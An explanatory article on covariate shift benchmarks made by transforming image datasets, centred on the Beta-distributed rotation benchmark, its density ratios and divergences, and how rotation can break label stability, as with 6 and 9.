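# Covariate shift benchmarks made by transforming image datasets

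## What is covariate shift, and why create it by transforming images?

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a machine-learning model change between training and later use, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) Researchers often create this shift deliberately to study it or to compare remedies. They take an existing collection of labelled images and rotate, blur or otherwise alter them in one way for training and in another way for testing. The result is a benchmark, a shared task for scoring and comparing methods.

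### How data can shift

A labelled image dataset is a sample of pairs: an image x and its label y. The joint distribution of the pairs splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), describes which images occur and how often. The second, p(y|x), gives the probability of each label for a given image. Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between training and test while p(y|x) stays the same. The setting goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which was motivated by sample surveys and designed experiments where the people or conditions observed do not mirror the whole population. For images, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used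 at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a stop sign keeps the same label.

Besides covariate shift, a distribution can undergo label shift or concept shift. Label shift is a change in p(y), the proportions of the labels, while p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a classifier trained on 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. People do not photograph all categories equally often, so the proportions are very different when the classifier is used. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. The same chapter gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so one photograph of a bottle might be labelled "soda" in one region and "pop" in another. This three-way split is common, but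 the terminology varies. Some authors call label shift "prior probability shift", and Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with the arrival of an entirely new class.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped with no change in the pictures, no amount of unlabelled data would reveal it. According to Dive into Deep Learning, the natural assumption depends on the direction of cause. Covariate shift suits cases where x causes y, and label shift suits cases where y causes x, as a disease causes its symptoms. Images of handwriting seem to fit label shift, since the writer intends a digit before drawing it. However, the chapter adds that covariate shift can still apply when the label can be determined from the image with certainty, because p(y|x) then stays constant in either causal direction, and benchmarks built from transformed images rely on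 this condition.

### Why ordinary training optimizes the wrong average

A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly a model f does on one example. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The quantity that matters in use is the test risk, the expected loss over the test distribution:

R(f) = E_test[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Nobody can compute this during training, because the labelled test data are not available. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is the formal name for ordinary training, puts an average over the n training examples in its place and looks for the model that makes the average smallest:

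minimize (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the average training loss is a sound substitute for the expected test loss when training and test data come from the same distribution. If p(x) changes between training and test, the training average still converges as n grows, but to the expected loss over the training distribution.

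Covariate shift can lead ERM to select the model that does worse on the test set, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 90% of training images are upright and 10% are tilted, and that the test set reverses these proportions. Model A misclassifies 2% of upright images and 40% of tilted ones, while model B misclassifies 8% and 10%. On the training distribution, A has an average error of 5.8% and B has 8.2%, so ERM selects A. On the test distribution, A's error is 36.2% and B's is 9.8%. The labels have not changed, and a larger training set with the same proportions would make ERM more certain to select A.

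The example depends on a trade-off between the two kinds of image. If some available model were right about both, it would do best under either average and the shift would do no harm. Shimodaira showed that, as the sample grows, unweighted training is optimal if the model class contains the true relation between x and y; otherwise, the best weight for each example is the ratio of the test density to the training density. For moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between uniform weights and this ratio.

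*Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's 2012 textbook on covariate shift, illustrates the case where weights help. The training points lie on the left of a curve and the test points on the right, and the model can only fit a straight line. An ordinary fit follows the training points and misses the test region. A weighted fit nearly ignores the points furthest to the left and roughly matches the slope on the right.

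In a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey concluded from the same kind of picture that if p(y|x) is the same everywhere, a good enough model of it needs no adjustment when p(x) changes. He saw weighting as a way to save computation, because it lets a model that is too simple for the whole problem fit the part that matters. This is right when the model is flexible enough and there is enough data to fit it everywhere. With few tilted images to learn from, even a very flexible model may get them wrong.

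### The importance-weighting identity

The remedy that Shimodaira proposed rests on a short piece of algebra. Because p(y|x) is common to training and test, the test risk can be rewritten as an expectation over the training distribution:

R(f) = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) p_test(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) [p_test(x) / p_train(x)] p_train(x) dy dx = E_train[ r(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The second line only multiplies and divides by p_train(x). The ratio r(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x) is called the density ratio, or the importance. Importance weighting means multiplying each training loss by r(x) before averaging. In the invented example, r(x) is 1/9 for upright images and 9 for tilted ones. With those weights, the error rates on the training data are 36.2% for A and 9.8% for B, the same as on the test data, so B becomes the choice. In practice r(x) is unknown and must be estimated, and a few very large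 weights can make the weighted average erratic.

The division is valid only where p_train(x) is greater than zero. The identity therefore requires the training distribution's support, the set of inputs that can occur under it, to cover the test distribution's support. If the training set had contained no tilted images, no weight on the upright ones could have made up for the missing errors. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that with full coverage the expected weighted training loss equals the test risk for every classifier. They also prove that without full coverage, and with a loss that is always positive, the expected weighted loss is strictly lower than the test risk for every classifier, because the sum omits test inputs that cannot occur in training.

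An objective that is too low can still lead to a good classifier. Fang and colleagues trained on points from the two left-hand squares of a two-by-two grid and tested on all four squares. Importance weighting worked well in one version of this task and failed completely in another. A practitioner cannot tell from the weighted loss which version they face.

Missing support also undermines the definition of covariate shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that p_train(y|x) has no determinate value at inputs that cannot occur in training. The usual measures of concept shift average the difference between p_train(y|x) and p_test(y|x), so they can take any value on such inputs. Saying that p(y|x) "stayed the same" on these inputs requires an assumption about how labels extend to them, which no training data can check.

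### What transforming a dataset buys

To create a synthetic shift, a researcher applies a transformation of random strength to each labeled image and keeps the label. The strengths come from one distribution for training images and another for test images. Zhang, Yamane and colleagues did this with rotation in *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), drawing the angles from two mirrored Beta distributions.

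The most obvious advantage of transforming existing images is that their labels can be reused. Annotation is often the main cost of a new test set, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu et al., 2026) notes that it is cumbersome and expensive for medical images. A rotated picture of a shoe doesn't need to be labelled again, provided that rotation doesn't change the label.

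Transforming images also makes the cause of the shift known. If accuracy falls after rotation and nothing else has changed, then rotation is responsible. By contrast, one of the cases that Hodge and colleagues list is a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. Vehicle types, weather and road layout all differ at once, and any of them could cause a drop in the performance of the car's vision system. Dive into Deep Learning describes a similar medical case, from a startup that some of its authors had advised. The startup was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and recruited university students as its healthy comparison group. Patients and students differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption, so a classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly without detecting the disease. The book says conventional correction was unlikely to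 help.

A transformation has a parameter that sets its strength, so an experimenter can increase the shift in steps and plot accuracy against it, unlike real fog, which does not vary in controlled steps. The experimenter can also keep everything else fixed. Training and test images come from the same base collection, so they share cameras and annotators, and the class proportions stay the same if the strength is drawn independently of the label. By contrast, Abdelsamea and colleagues describe imaging protocols, annotation practices and the mix of diseases in hospitals as changing simultaneously, which combines covariate, label and concept shift in one dataset.

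A natural shift, between sets of unmodified images collected differently, may offer one or another of these advantages, but not all of them together. The drawback of a programmed shift is that it is artificially pure, with covariate shift occurring alone. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) records the criticism that covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is too narrow an assumption for common adaptation problems, and analyses a type of shift that includes both. Experiments are needed to determine how far results on a pure, programmed shift carry over to mixed ones.

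Much of this work starts from a handful of base datasets:

- MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, from 0 to 9.
- Fashion-MNIST copies MNIST's size and format but shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags.
- Kuzushiji-MNIST, again in the same format, shows ten cursive characters from old Japanese books.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
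- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs from the web, and its most common version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories.

### Three tasks on the same images

The same transformed images can be used for different tests, depending on which data a method can use before testing. In adaptation, the method gets labelled training images and unlabelled images from the test distribution. For rotated digits, these would be labelled digits that are mostly upright and unlabelled digits that are steeply rotated. Importance weighting is an adaptation method because estimating r(x) requires inputs from both distributions.

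In domain generalization, a method trains on several labelled datasets, called domains, that differ from one another, and is tested on a new domain whose inputs are withheld during training. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) defines the goal as minimizing prediction error on that unseen domain. For example, the training domains might be digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and the test domain digits rotated by 60 degrees. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) explains that this is possible only if some statistical regularity holds across every domain, including the unseen one, and that the method has to find this regularity by comparing the training domains.

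In the plain robustness setting, the method gets even less data, with only one training set and nothing from the test distribution. Typically, a classifier is trained on ordinary photographs and tested on blurred ones. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) covers a closely related setting called single-source domain generalization, which it distinguishes from ordinary supervised learning by the clear shift between training and test data. With a single source, the model can't learn from differences between domains, so any robustness to the shift has to come from its design, its earlier training or changes the researcher makes to the training images.

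Scores from the three tasks are not directly comparable. An adaptation method that reaches 80% on rotated digits has already used thousands of unlabeled rotated digits, and it is harder for a classifier to reach 80% without them.

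## How does the benchmark with Beta-distributed rotations work?

Zhang and colleagues built their rotation benchmark to compare adaptation methods. It appears in the May 2021 extended version of their paper and uses base images from Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST.

### Building the image sets

Both datasets come with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A pair of numbers (a, b) sets the strength of the shift, and the construction has three steps:

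1. Rotate each training image by 180° times a random number from the distribution Beta(a, b), and keep its label. Most of these angles are below 90°.
2. Rotate each test image by 180° times a random number from Beta(b, a), the same distribution with its parameters swapped. Most of these angles are above 90°. The labels serve only for scoring.
3. Return to the original training images, rotate each one by a new angle from Beta(b, a), and discard the label. The results are the unlabelled test inputs that an adaptation method may use.

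Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment at three levels of shift, with (a, b) equal to (2, 4), (2, 5) and, for the strongest shift, (2, 6).

The benchmark includes the third step because the experiment is inductive, meaning that the trained model has to classify images it has never processed. If a method used the 10,000 test images as its unlabelled inputs, its score would partly reflect adaptation to those particular images. In their review, Lu and colleagues make the separation between test and training images explicit by giving them different symbols. The drawback of the third step is that every unlabelled image shows the same shoe or character as one of the labelled images, at another angle.

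Each image gets one angle, which stays fixed for the whole experiment. Image-processing software often draws a new random rotation every time a training program reads an image, so anyone rebuilding the benchmark has to make sure the angles don't change. Zhang and colleagues trained their baseline classifiers for 200 passes over the data. With a new draw on each pass, a classifier would see up to 200 versions of every image, including many at steep angles that are very rare in the fixed set. The paper doesn't specify the direction of rotation or the interpolation rule, which computes pixel values for the turned grid, so a rebuilder has to choose both.

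For tables of numerical data, Zhang and colleagues created covariate shift without altering any example. They scored each example along a random direction in the input space and assigned it to the training set with a probability that rose steeply with the score. They tried several directions and kept the one on which an ordinary classifier generalized worst, so the difficulty of those tasks depends partly on how that classifier failed. The rotation benchmark instead uses three levels fixed in advance and keeps every image in its original training or test set.

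### The Beta distribution and its mirror image

A Beta distribution describes a random number t between 0 and 1. Its density is

p(t) = t^(a−1) (1−t)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. A larger a pushes t towards 1 and a larger b pushes it towards 0. For the mildest level, the training density is 20 t(1−t)³.

When a and b are whole numbers, the rotation angles can be described using spins of a pointer. If a pointer is spun five times and stops each time at a uniformly random angle between 0° and 180°, the second smallest angle has the same distribution as a training angle at level (2, 4), and the second largest has the same distribution as a test angle. Level (2, 5) corresponds to six spins and level (2, 6) to seven. With more spins, the second smallest angle tends to be smaller and the second largest tends to be larger, so the two distributions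 move apart.

Swapping a and b has the same effect as replacing t with 1−t. An angle of 30° is therefore as likely in training as 150° is in the test, and the two density curves are mirror images around 90°. A rotation by 150° is a half-turn followed by a 30° rotation in the opposite direction, so the test set is in effect a training-style set turned upside down and tilted the other way. This symmetry helps in interpreting a fall in accuracy, because the test angles are just as varied as the training angles, whereas strongly blurred images also contain less information.

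The design works only if the angles are restricted to a half-circle. Rotations of 0° and 360° give the same orientation, so if t = 1 stood for a full turn, images with t near 0 would have almost the same orientation as images with t near 1. Many training and test images would then look alike despite having very different values of t. A rotation of 180° takes the image as far from its original orientation as possible.

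Many training images are rotated substantially, so the common summary that training images have small rotations and test images large ones is imprecise. The most likely training angle is 45° at the mildest level and 30° at the strongest, and the density falls to zero at 0°. Only 5.9%, 8.3% and 11.0% of training images at the three levels are within 15° of their original orientation. Because a classifier trained on this benchmark gets few upright images, its accuracy is not comparable with published accuracies on ordinary Fashion-MNIST.

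### The density ratio of the angles

The Beta densities make the density ratio very simple. The calculations from here on follow from the published design and are not results that Zhang and colleagues report. Write t = angle/180° and divide the test density by the training density:

r(t) = [t^(b−1) (1−t)^(a−1) / B(b, a)] / [t^(a−1) (1−t)^(b−1) / B(a, b)]

The constants B(a, b) and B(b, a) are equal, so they cancel. Collecting the powers of t and of 1−t leaves

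r(t) = (t / (1−t))^(b−a)

The fraction t/(1−t) is the angle divided by its distance from 180°. At 150°, for example, it is 150/30 = 5. The three levels raise this fraction to the powers 2, 3 and 4.

| Angle | r at (2, 4) | r at (2, 5) | r at (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 120° | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 150° | 25 | 125 | 625 |
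| 170° | 289 | 4,913 | 83,521 |

The ratio always equals 1 at 90°, where the curves cross, and it rises without limit as the angle approaches 180°. At the strongest level, importance weighting would therefore multiply the loss on a training image at 150° by 625 and hardly count the loss on an image at 30°. The weights grow so fast that their variance is infinite at all three levels, which is a problem for the correction methods.

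### How far apart are the training and test angles?

Several standard measures can express the strength of each level as a number.

| | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean training angle | 60° | 51.4° | 45° |
| Mean test angle | 120° | 128.6° | 135° |
| Standard deviation of either | 32.1° | 28.7° | 26.0° |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.67 | 3.25 | 5.13 |
| Total variation distance | 0.625 | 0.781 | 0.875 |

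The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a+b), so the mean training angle at level (2, 5) is 180° × 2/7, or 51.4°, and the mean test angle is 180° × 5/7, or 128.6°. With each successive level, the means move further apart and both distributions become narrower. Across the levels, the gap between the means grows from 1.9 to 3.5 standard deviations.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over one distribution, of the logarithm of how much denser it is there than the other distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For training angles, the logarithm of the training density over the test density is −(b−a) log(t/(1−t)). The average of log t under Beta(a, b) is ψ(a) − ψ(a+b), and the average of log(1−t) is ψ(b) − ψ(a+b), as *On a divergence-based prior analysis of stick-breaking processes* (2023) sets out. Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the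 gamma function. The terms in ψ(a+b) cancel, and the divergence is

KL = (b−a) (ψ(b) − ψ(a))

The formula for any two Beta distributions, which *Beta Diffusion* (2023) derives, gives the same result when the second pair of parameters is the first pair reversed. For whole numbers, ψ(b) − ψ(a) is a short sum of fractions, 1/a + 1/(a+1) + … + 1/(b−1), so the entries are easy to check by hand:

- (2, 4): 2 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 1.67
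- (2, 5): 3 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 3.25
- (2, 6): 4 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 5.13

The divergence is worth checking by hand, because *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) shows that rounding errors can make a widely used software version of the general formula return negative values, which are impossible. The divergence is easier to interpret as a power of e, which gives the geometric mean, over training angles, of the ratio of training density to test density. This mean is about 5 at the mildest level, 26 at the middle level and 170 at the strongest.

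Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Here the difference is largest for the event "the angle is below 90°", because the training density is higher than the test density at every angle below 90° and lower at every angle above. At level (2, 4), a training angle is the second smallest of five spins, so it is below 90° unless fewer than two spins are, which has probability 6/32. So 26/32 of training angles are below 90°, against 6/32 of test angles, a difference of 20/32 = 0.625. The same calculation gives 50/64 = 0.781 with six spins and 112/128 = 0.875 with seven.

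Total variation distance also limits how well anyone could tell the two sets apart. Given one angle, drawn with equal chance from the training or the test distribution, the best strategy is to guess "training" below 90° and "test" above. This is right 81%, 89% and 94% of the time at the three levels. Even at the strongest level, about one angle in sixteen falls on the other distribution's side of 90°, and importance weighting relies on this overlap.

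### Where the training data run out

Zhang and colleagues assume that the training and test distributions have the same support, which holds here because both Beta densities are positive at every angle strictly between 0° and 180°. However, a finite training set may not cover that whole range. The next table gives the expected number of training images, out of 60,000, rotated beyond a given angle, followed by the share of test images rotated beyond it.

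| Beyond | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 11,250; 81.3% | 6,563; 89.1% | 3,750; 93.8% |
| 120° | 2,716; 53.9% | 1,070; 64.9% | 412; 73.7% |
| 150° | 201; 19.6% | 40; 26.3% | 8; 33.0% |
| 165° | 14; 5.9% | 1.3; 8.3% | 0.13; 11.0% |

At level (2, 4), a training angle exceeds 150° only if at most one of the pointer's five spins stops below 150°. A single spin stops beyond 150° with probability 1/6, so all five do with probability 1/7,776, and exactly four do with probability 25/7,776. The total is 26/7,776, or 0.33%, which is about 201 of the 60,000 training images. At level (2, 6), the probability of exceeding 150° is exactly 1/7,776, or about 8 images.

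At the strongest level, the eight training images rotated beyond 150° have to represent a third of the test set. Both datasets have ten equally large classes, so in a typical draw four or five classes would have no training image beyond 150°. For the weighted training loss to match the test loss on average, the training images beyond 150° need large weights, averaging about 59 at the mildest level, 396 at the middle level and 2,568 at the strongest.

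At the strongest level, the expected number of training images rotated beyond 165° is 0.13, so there is an 88% chance that the training set contains none. Yet 11% of test images are rotated that far. The two distributions have the same support, but when the training set has no images at these angles, the weighted loss omits that part of the test distribution, much as it would if the training distribution could not produce them. A larger training set would eventually include such images, but it takes about 460,000 training images to expect one.

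The shortage is less severe than these extremes suggest if a classifier can generalize between nearby angles. At the strongest level, the training set still has 3,750 images rotated beyond 90° and about 400 beyond 120°. A network that has learned to recognize a boot at 130° may well recognize one at 155°.

Redrawing the angles would also have its largest effect on the benchmark here. Over 200 passes with new angles each time, a classifier at the strongest level would be trained on about 1,500 images rotated beyond 150°, instead of the same 8 repeatedly. These would still be only 0.01% of its training images, but they would cover far more shapes and angles.

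### From the angle to the image

A learning method receives the rotated image but not the angle. Importance weighting is defined by the density ratio of the image, r(x), whereas the formula above gives only the density ratio of the angle. The two ratios can differ because different combinations of original image and angle may produce the same rotated image.

To connect them, write θ for the angle. The base images come from the same source in training and test, and the angle does not depend on the image, so the distribution of pictures at a given angle, p(x|θ), is the same in both. The test density of a picture is then

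p_test(x) = ∫ p(x|θ) p_test(θ) dθ = ∫ p(x|θ) r(θ) p_train(θ) dθ

Dividing by p_train(x) turns p(x|θ) p_train(θ) into the probability of each angle given the picture, and the result is

r(x) = E_train[ r(θ) | x ]

The ratio for an image is the average of the ratios for all the angles that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each angle is in the training set given that image. Brehmer, Louppe and colleagues (2018), in *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference*, proved the same relation for scientific simulators, in which hidden random steps produce a visible output. Their introductory example is a board of nails through which balls fall into bins. Balls can reach the same bin by different paths, and the ratio for the bin is the average of the ratios for those paths. In the rotation benchmark, the angle and the base image together correspond to the path.

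Suppose, for example, that a plain square object looks identical after a quarter-turn, and that a picture shows it tilted by 30°. The true angle could be 30° or 120°. At level (2, 4), the training density is about 1.93 at 30° and 0.49 at 120°, so the probabilities of the two angles given the picture are about 79.6% and 20.4%. The angle ratios are 0.04 at 30° and 4 at 120°, and the image ratio is their weighted average, 0.796 × 0.04 + 0.204 × 4, or about 0.85. Weighting by the true angle would give one copy of this picture a hundred times the weight of another, although the pixels are the same and a classifier must treat them identically.

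Weighting by the angle ratio gives the test risk in expectation, because only the distribution of the angle has changed. Weighting by the image ratio does too, provided that p(y|x) is the same in training and test. That condition can fail if the same image could have different labels depending on the rotation angle, as with a 6 and an upside-down 9. When the condition holds, the image ratio has the advantage of varying less, because it averages out differences in the angle ratio that a classifier can't detect from the image.

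The image ratio equals the angle ratio r(θ) when the image determines the angle. If an image could have come from more than one angle, the two ratios differ for at least some of those angles, because r(θ) rises steadily and so has a different value at each angle. If every base image were a centred, featureless disc, rotation would change nothing, so the image ratio would be 1 everywhere and there would be no covariate shift, however large the difference between a and b.

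The divergences in the table are therefore upper limits for the images. By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same procedure cannot increase the KL divergence between them. *LatentFlow* (2026) applies this rule to outputs generated from a hidden random variable, just as the images here are generated from an angle. The image-level divergences are at most 1.67, 3.25 and 5.13 nats, and they reach these values only if the angle can be recovered from the image. The same holds for total variation distance.

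Neural networks can estimate the rotation angle of an ordinary photograph fairly accurately. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained networks on rotations anywhere in the full circle and reached an average error of 3.76° on COCO 2017, a large collection of everyday scenes. Errors this small still matter for the weights, because mistaking 150° for 153.76° multiplies the angle ratio by about 1.4 at the mildest level and 1.9 at the strongest. The 28 by 28 pixel images in Kuzushiji-MNIST have less detail than photographs and lack cues such as horizons and standing people. A handwritten character can also lean before it is rotated, so a leaning character rotated by 50° can resemble an upright one rotated by 60°. The image and angle ratios therefore probably differ noticeably on Kuzushiji-MNIST, but measuring the difference would take an experiment like Woehrer's on the rotated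 characters.

Rotating an image can also leave traces that reveal the angle regardless of what the image shows. Turning a photograph inside a square frame leaves empty corners, whose size depends on the angle. For this reason, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020) avoided rotation when testing on natural images and changed brightness and contrast instead. Cropping the corners away is not always enough, because Woehrer found that JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of eight-pixel blocks that turns with the photograph. One network's average error in estimating the angle was 2.84° with this grid intact, and 24.45° once the test images had been saved again after rotation. Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST have black backgrounds, so black corners largely blend in, but interpolation and objects cut off by the frame may still reveal the angle. If they do, the image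 ratio moves closer to the angle ratio, and a method can estimate its weights more easily than it could if someone had physically turned a garment before photographing it.

A method can estimate r(x) without knowing any angles by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The third construction step provides exactly as many unlabelled test inputs as there are training images, so r(x) = s(x)/(1−s(x)), where s(x) is the ideal classifier's probability that an image is a test input. Zhang and colleagues used this classification task to pretrain the network that produces the weights in their method. The benchmark's designer knows every angle and can therefore check such estimates against the exact angle ratio, which is seldom possible with a natural shift.

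### Which features are realistic?

The overlap between the two distributions is realistic, because many practical shifts change how common a condition is without creating a wholly new one. For example, a camera on a loosening mount takes a few steeply tilted pictures at the start and more as time passes. It is also realistic that there is almost no training data at the far end, since rare conditions are thinly covered. Real shifts also vary in strength, as a mount can loosen a little or a lot, and a method that works only at the mildest level is of limited use. However, the three levels do not cover this range evenly. The divergence doubles from the first level to the second and rises by a further 58% to the third, and no level is mild enough for the distributions to overlap almost completely.

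For convenience, the benchmark changes only the rotation of the images, whereas a loose camera mount would probably also blur the picture and change what is in view. The ratio depends only on the angle and rises steadily from 0° to 180°. This makes it much easier to estimate than a ratio that depends on lighting, viewpoint and background together, even though the method has to infer the angle from 784 pixels.

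The training and test distributions mirror each other mainly for mathematical convenience. Mirroring makes the constants cancel, gives the ratio its short formula and makes the KL divergence the same in both directions. In general, the divergence depends on the direction. If training angles were spread evenly over the half-circle and test angles followed Beta(3, 3), which bunches them around 90°, the divergence would be 0.60 nats from training to test and 0.27 from test to training. A deployed system's new conditions need not mirror its old ones. A common worry is a shift from narrow to broad conditions, as when a model trained in one hospital is used in many. The mirrored design cannot represent this shift because its training and test distributions always have the same spread.

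Sharing base images between the labelled and unlabelled sets makes the task easier in a less visible way. Both sets show the same 60,000 objects, so the network that estimates the weights cannot treat a chance difference in the mix of shoes and shirts as part of the shift. In deployment, the unlabelled inputs would show new objects, and some chance differences would be unavoidable. Importance weighting does not match images across the two sets, but a method that could match each unlabelled image with the labelled image of the same object could copy the label across. This would produce 60,000 labelled examples at test angles and remove the shortage that the benchmark is meant to create. A builder can prevent this by using half of the training images for labelled inputs and the other half for unlabelled ones, but that leaves only 30,000 of each.

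## Does rotating an image change only the input and not the label?

The rotation benchmark is an example of covariate shift only if p(y|x) is the same in training and test. Its builders keep the label of every image they rotate. Even if every label is right, p(y|x) can change, because it depends on all the images that could end up as the same picture.

### Kept labels and stable label probabilities

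Consider a picture x that could have come from more than one class. In each set, p(y|x) is the share of each class among the rotated images that look like x. With θ for the angle and r(θ) for its density ratio, as before, the test density of a picture together with its label is

p_test(x, y) = ∫ p(x, y|θ) r(θ) p_train(θ) dθ = p_train(x, y) E_train[ r(θ) | x, y ]

Dividing by p_test(x), which equals p_train(x) r(x), gives

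p_test(y|x) = p_train(y|x) × E_train[ r(θ) | x, y ] / r(x)

The label probabilities stay the same only if every class that could have produced the picture has the same average angle ratio. A pullover and a coat that look identical at 40° meet this condition because both imply an angle of 40°. The classifier will confuse them, but equally often in both sets. A round 0 also meets the condition because only one class fits, even though the angle is uncertain. The condition fails when both the class and the angle are uncertain and the likely angles differ by class.

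### When a 6 becomes a 9

Rotation can change which label is more likely for a given picture, and handwritten digits are the standard example. Suppose that MNIST images are rotated at the strongest Beta level, left or right at random, and that a half-turn makes a 6 look exactly like a 9. A 6 turned by 170° one way is then the same picture as a 9 turned by 10° the other way. Training angles follow Beta(2, 6), whose density is 1.75 at 10° and 0.000021 at 170°. With equal numbers of both digits, the odds that the picture is a 9 are 83,521 to 1. Test angles follow Beta(6, 2), which swaps the two densities, so the same odds now favour a 6. The more likely label for the picture therefore changes between training and test, even though each image is still labelled with the digit its writer meant.

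The best rule in training is to choose whichever digit, 6 or 9, needs a rotation of less than 90°. This rule misclassifies 6.25% of the 6s and 9s in training and 93.75% in the test set. Since the two digits make up about a fifth of MNIST, these errors lower test accuracy by nearly 19 percentage points, while the best rule for the test set would lower it by only about one. Weighting by the image ratio r(x) cannot close this gap, because it multiplies the weight of both labels for an image by the same number. Weighting by the angle ratio could, but it requires knowing the angles.

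The direction of rotation matters a great deal. The angles in the original benchmark are all positive, so every image probably turns the same way. If so, upright 9s would cover one half of the circle, and upright 6s, which look like upside-down 9s, would cover the other. The two would overlap only because people write at a slant. For example, a 9 that leans 20° against the direction of rotation and then turns by 10° matches an upright 6 turned by 170°. Even if such 9s were a hundred times rarer than upright 6s, the odds in training would be 835 to 1 in favour of a 9, while in the test the same image would almost certainly be a 6. The number of affected images depends on how much the handwriting varies. The published results involve no digits, but anyone who rebuilds the benchmark with digits and random directions gets a different kind of shift.

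In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) built their rotated MNIST from classes 0 to 8 only, so an upside-down 6 can't be confused with a 9. They measured invariance, which is how little a network's output changes as the image turns in steps of 45°. A perfectly invariant network must give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same answer, so it could not also be accurate if the data included 9s.

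*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* instead limits the average rotation of MNIST digits to 60° in either direction, on the grounds that large angles do not preserve labels. Two rotations within this limit differ by at most 120°, which is less than a half-turn. But the limit applies only to the average, so individual images can exceed it. In one set of tests, the average is 30° and the standard deviation rises to 25°, at which point about 12% of the images are rotated by more than 60°. A strict limit of 60° would be no use for the Beta benchmark, because it would exclude more than 99% of the test images at the strongest level.

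A more selective approach is to identify the ambiguous images. In *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026) needed rotated digits for a model that predicts the angle from the image. They turned each of the 60,000 MNIST training images by 90°, 180° and 270°, and kept a turned copy as an extra entry if a classifier assigned it to any digit with at least 0.9999 confidence. They then rotated each of the resulting 82,483 entries by a random angle. Ambiguous digits therefore stay in the dataset with several valid angles.

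For a covariate shift benchmark, this filter is too broad. It accepts both a 0 that still looks like a 0 and a 6 that has become a 9, but only the second changes p(y|x). In a later experiment, Meidler and colleagues generated digits meant to be equally likely to have an angle of 0° or 180°. They mostly obtained 8s, 0s, 1s and 6s, and the first three keep their label when upside down. A benchmark builder could adapt the filter to remove only images to which the classifier assigns a different digit with high confidence after rotation. The result would still depend on the classifier, which was trained on digits tilted by at most 10° and may assign high confidence to shapes that no person would read as a digit.

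### What rotation leaves in the pixels

Rotating a photograph also leaves marks unrelated to the object, such as black triangles in the four corners. The triangles cover 7% of the frame at 10° and 17% at 45°, and an equal area of the original is cut off. The slope of the triangles' edges indicates the angle, except that angles a quarter-turn apart, such as 15° and 105°, produce the same slopes.

A model that estimates the density ratio can use these edges. At the strongest Beta level, edges at 15° are about 2.2 times as common in training as in the test, so the triangles alone give only a weak hint. They help much more if the model can also tell roughly which way up the object is, because it can then distinguish an angle of 15°, where the ratio is 0.00007, from one of 105°, where it is 3.8.

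Interpolation also changes the image, though less visibly. After a rotation, the new pixels usually fall between the old ones, and the common bilinear rule sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. Averaging blurs fine detail and smooths out noise. If the noise in different pixels is independent, about four-ninths of its variance remains on average. Rotations of 90° and 180° need no averaging because they map the pixel grid onto itself. If the training images are unrotated and the test images are rotated, smoothness alone can distinguish the two sets. Smoothness is less informative in the Beta benchmark, where almost every image in both sets has been interpolated.

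The triangles and smoothing that rotation leaves in an image can't be used to tell a rotated 6 from a rotated 9. A half-turn leaves the image frame and pixel grid unchanged, so a 6 turned by 170° has the same triangles and smoothing as a 9 turned by 10° in the opposite direction.

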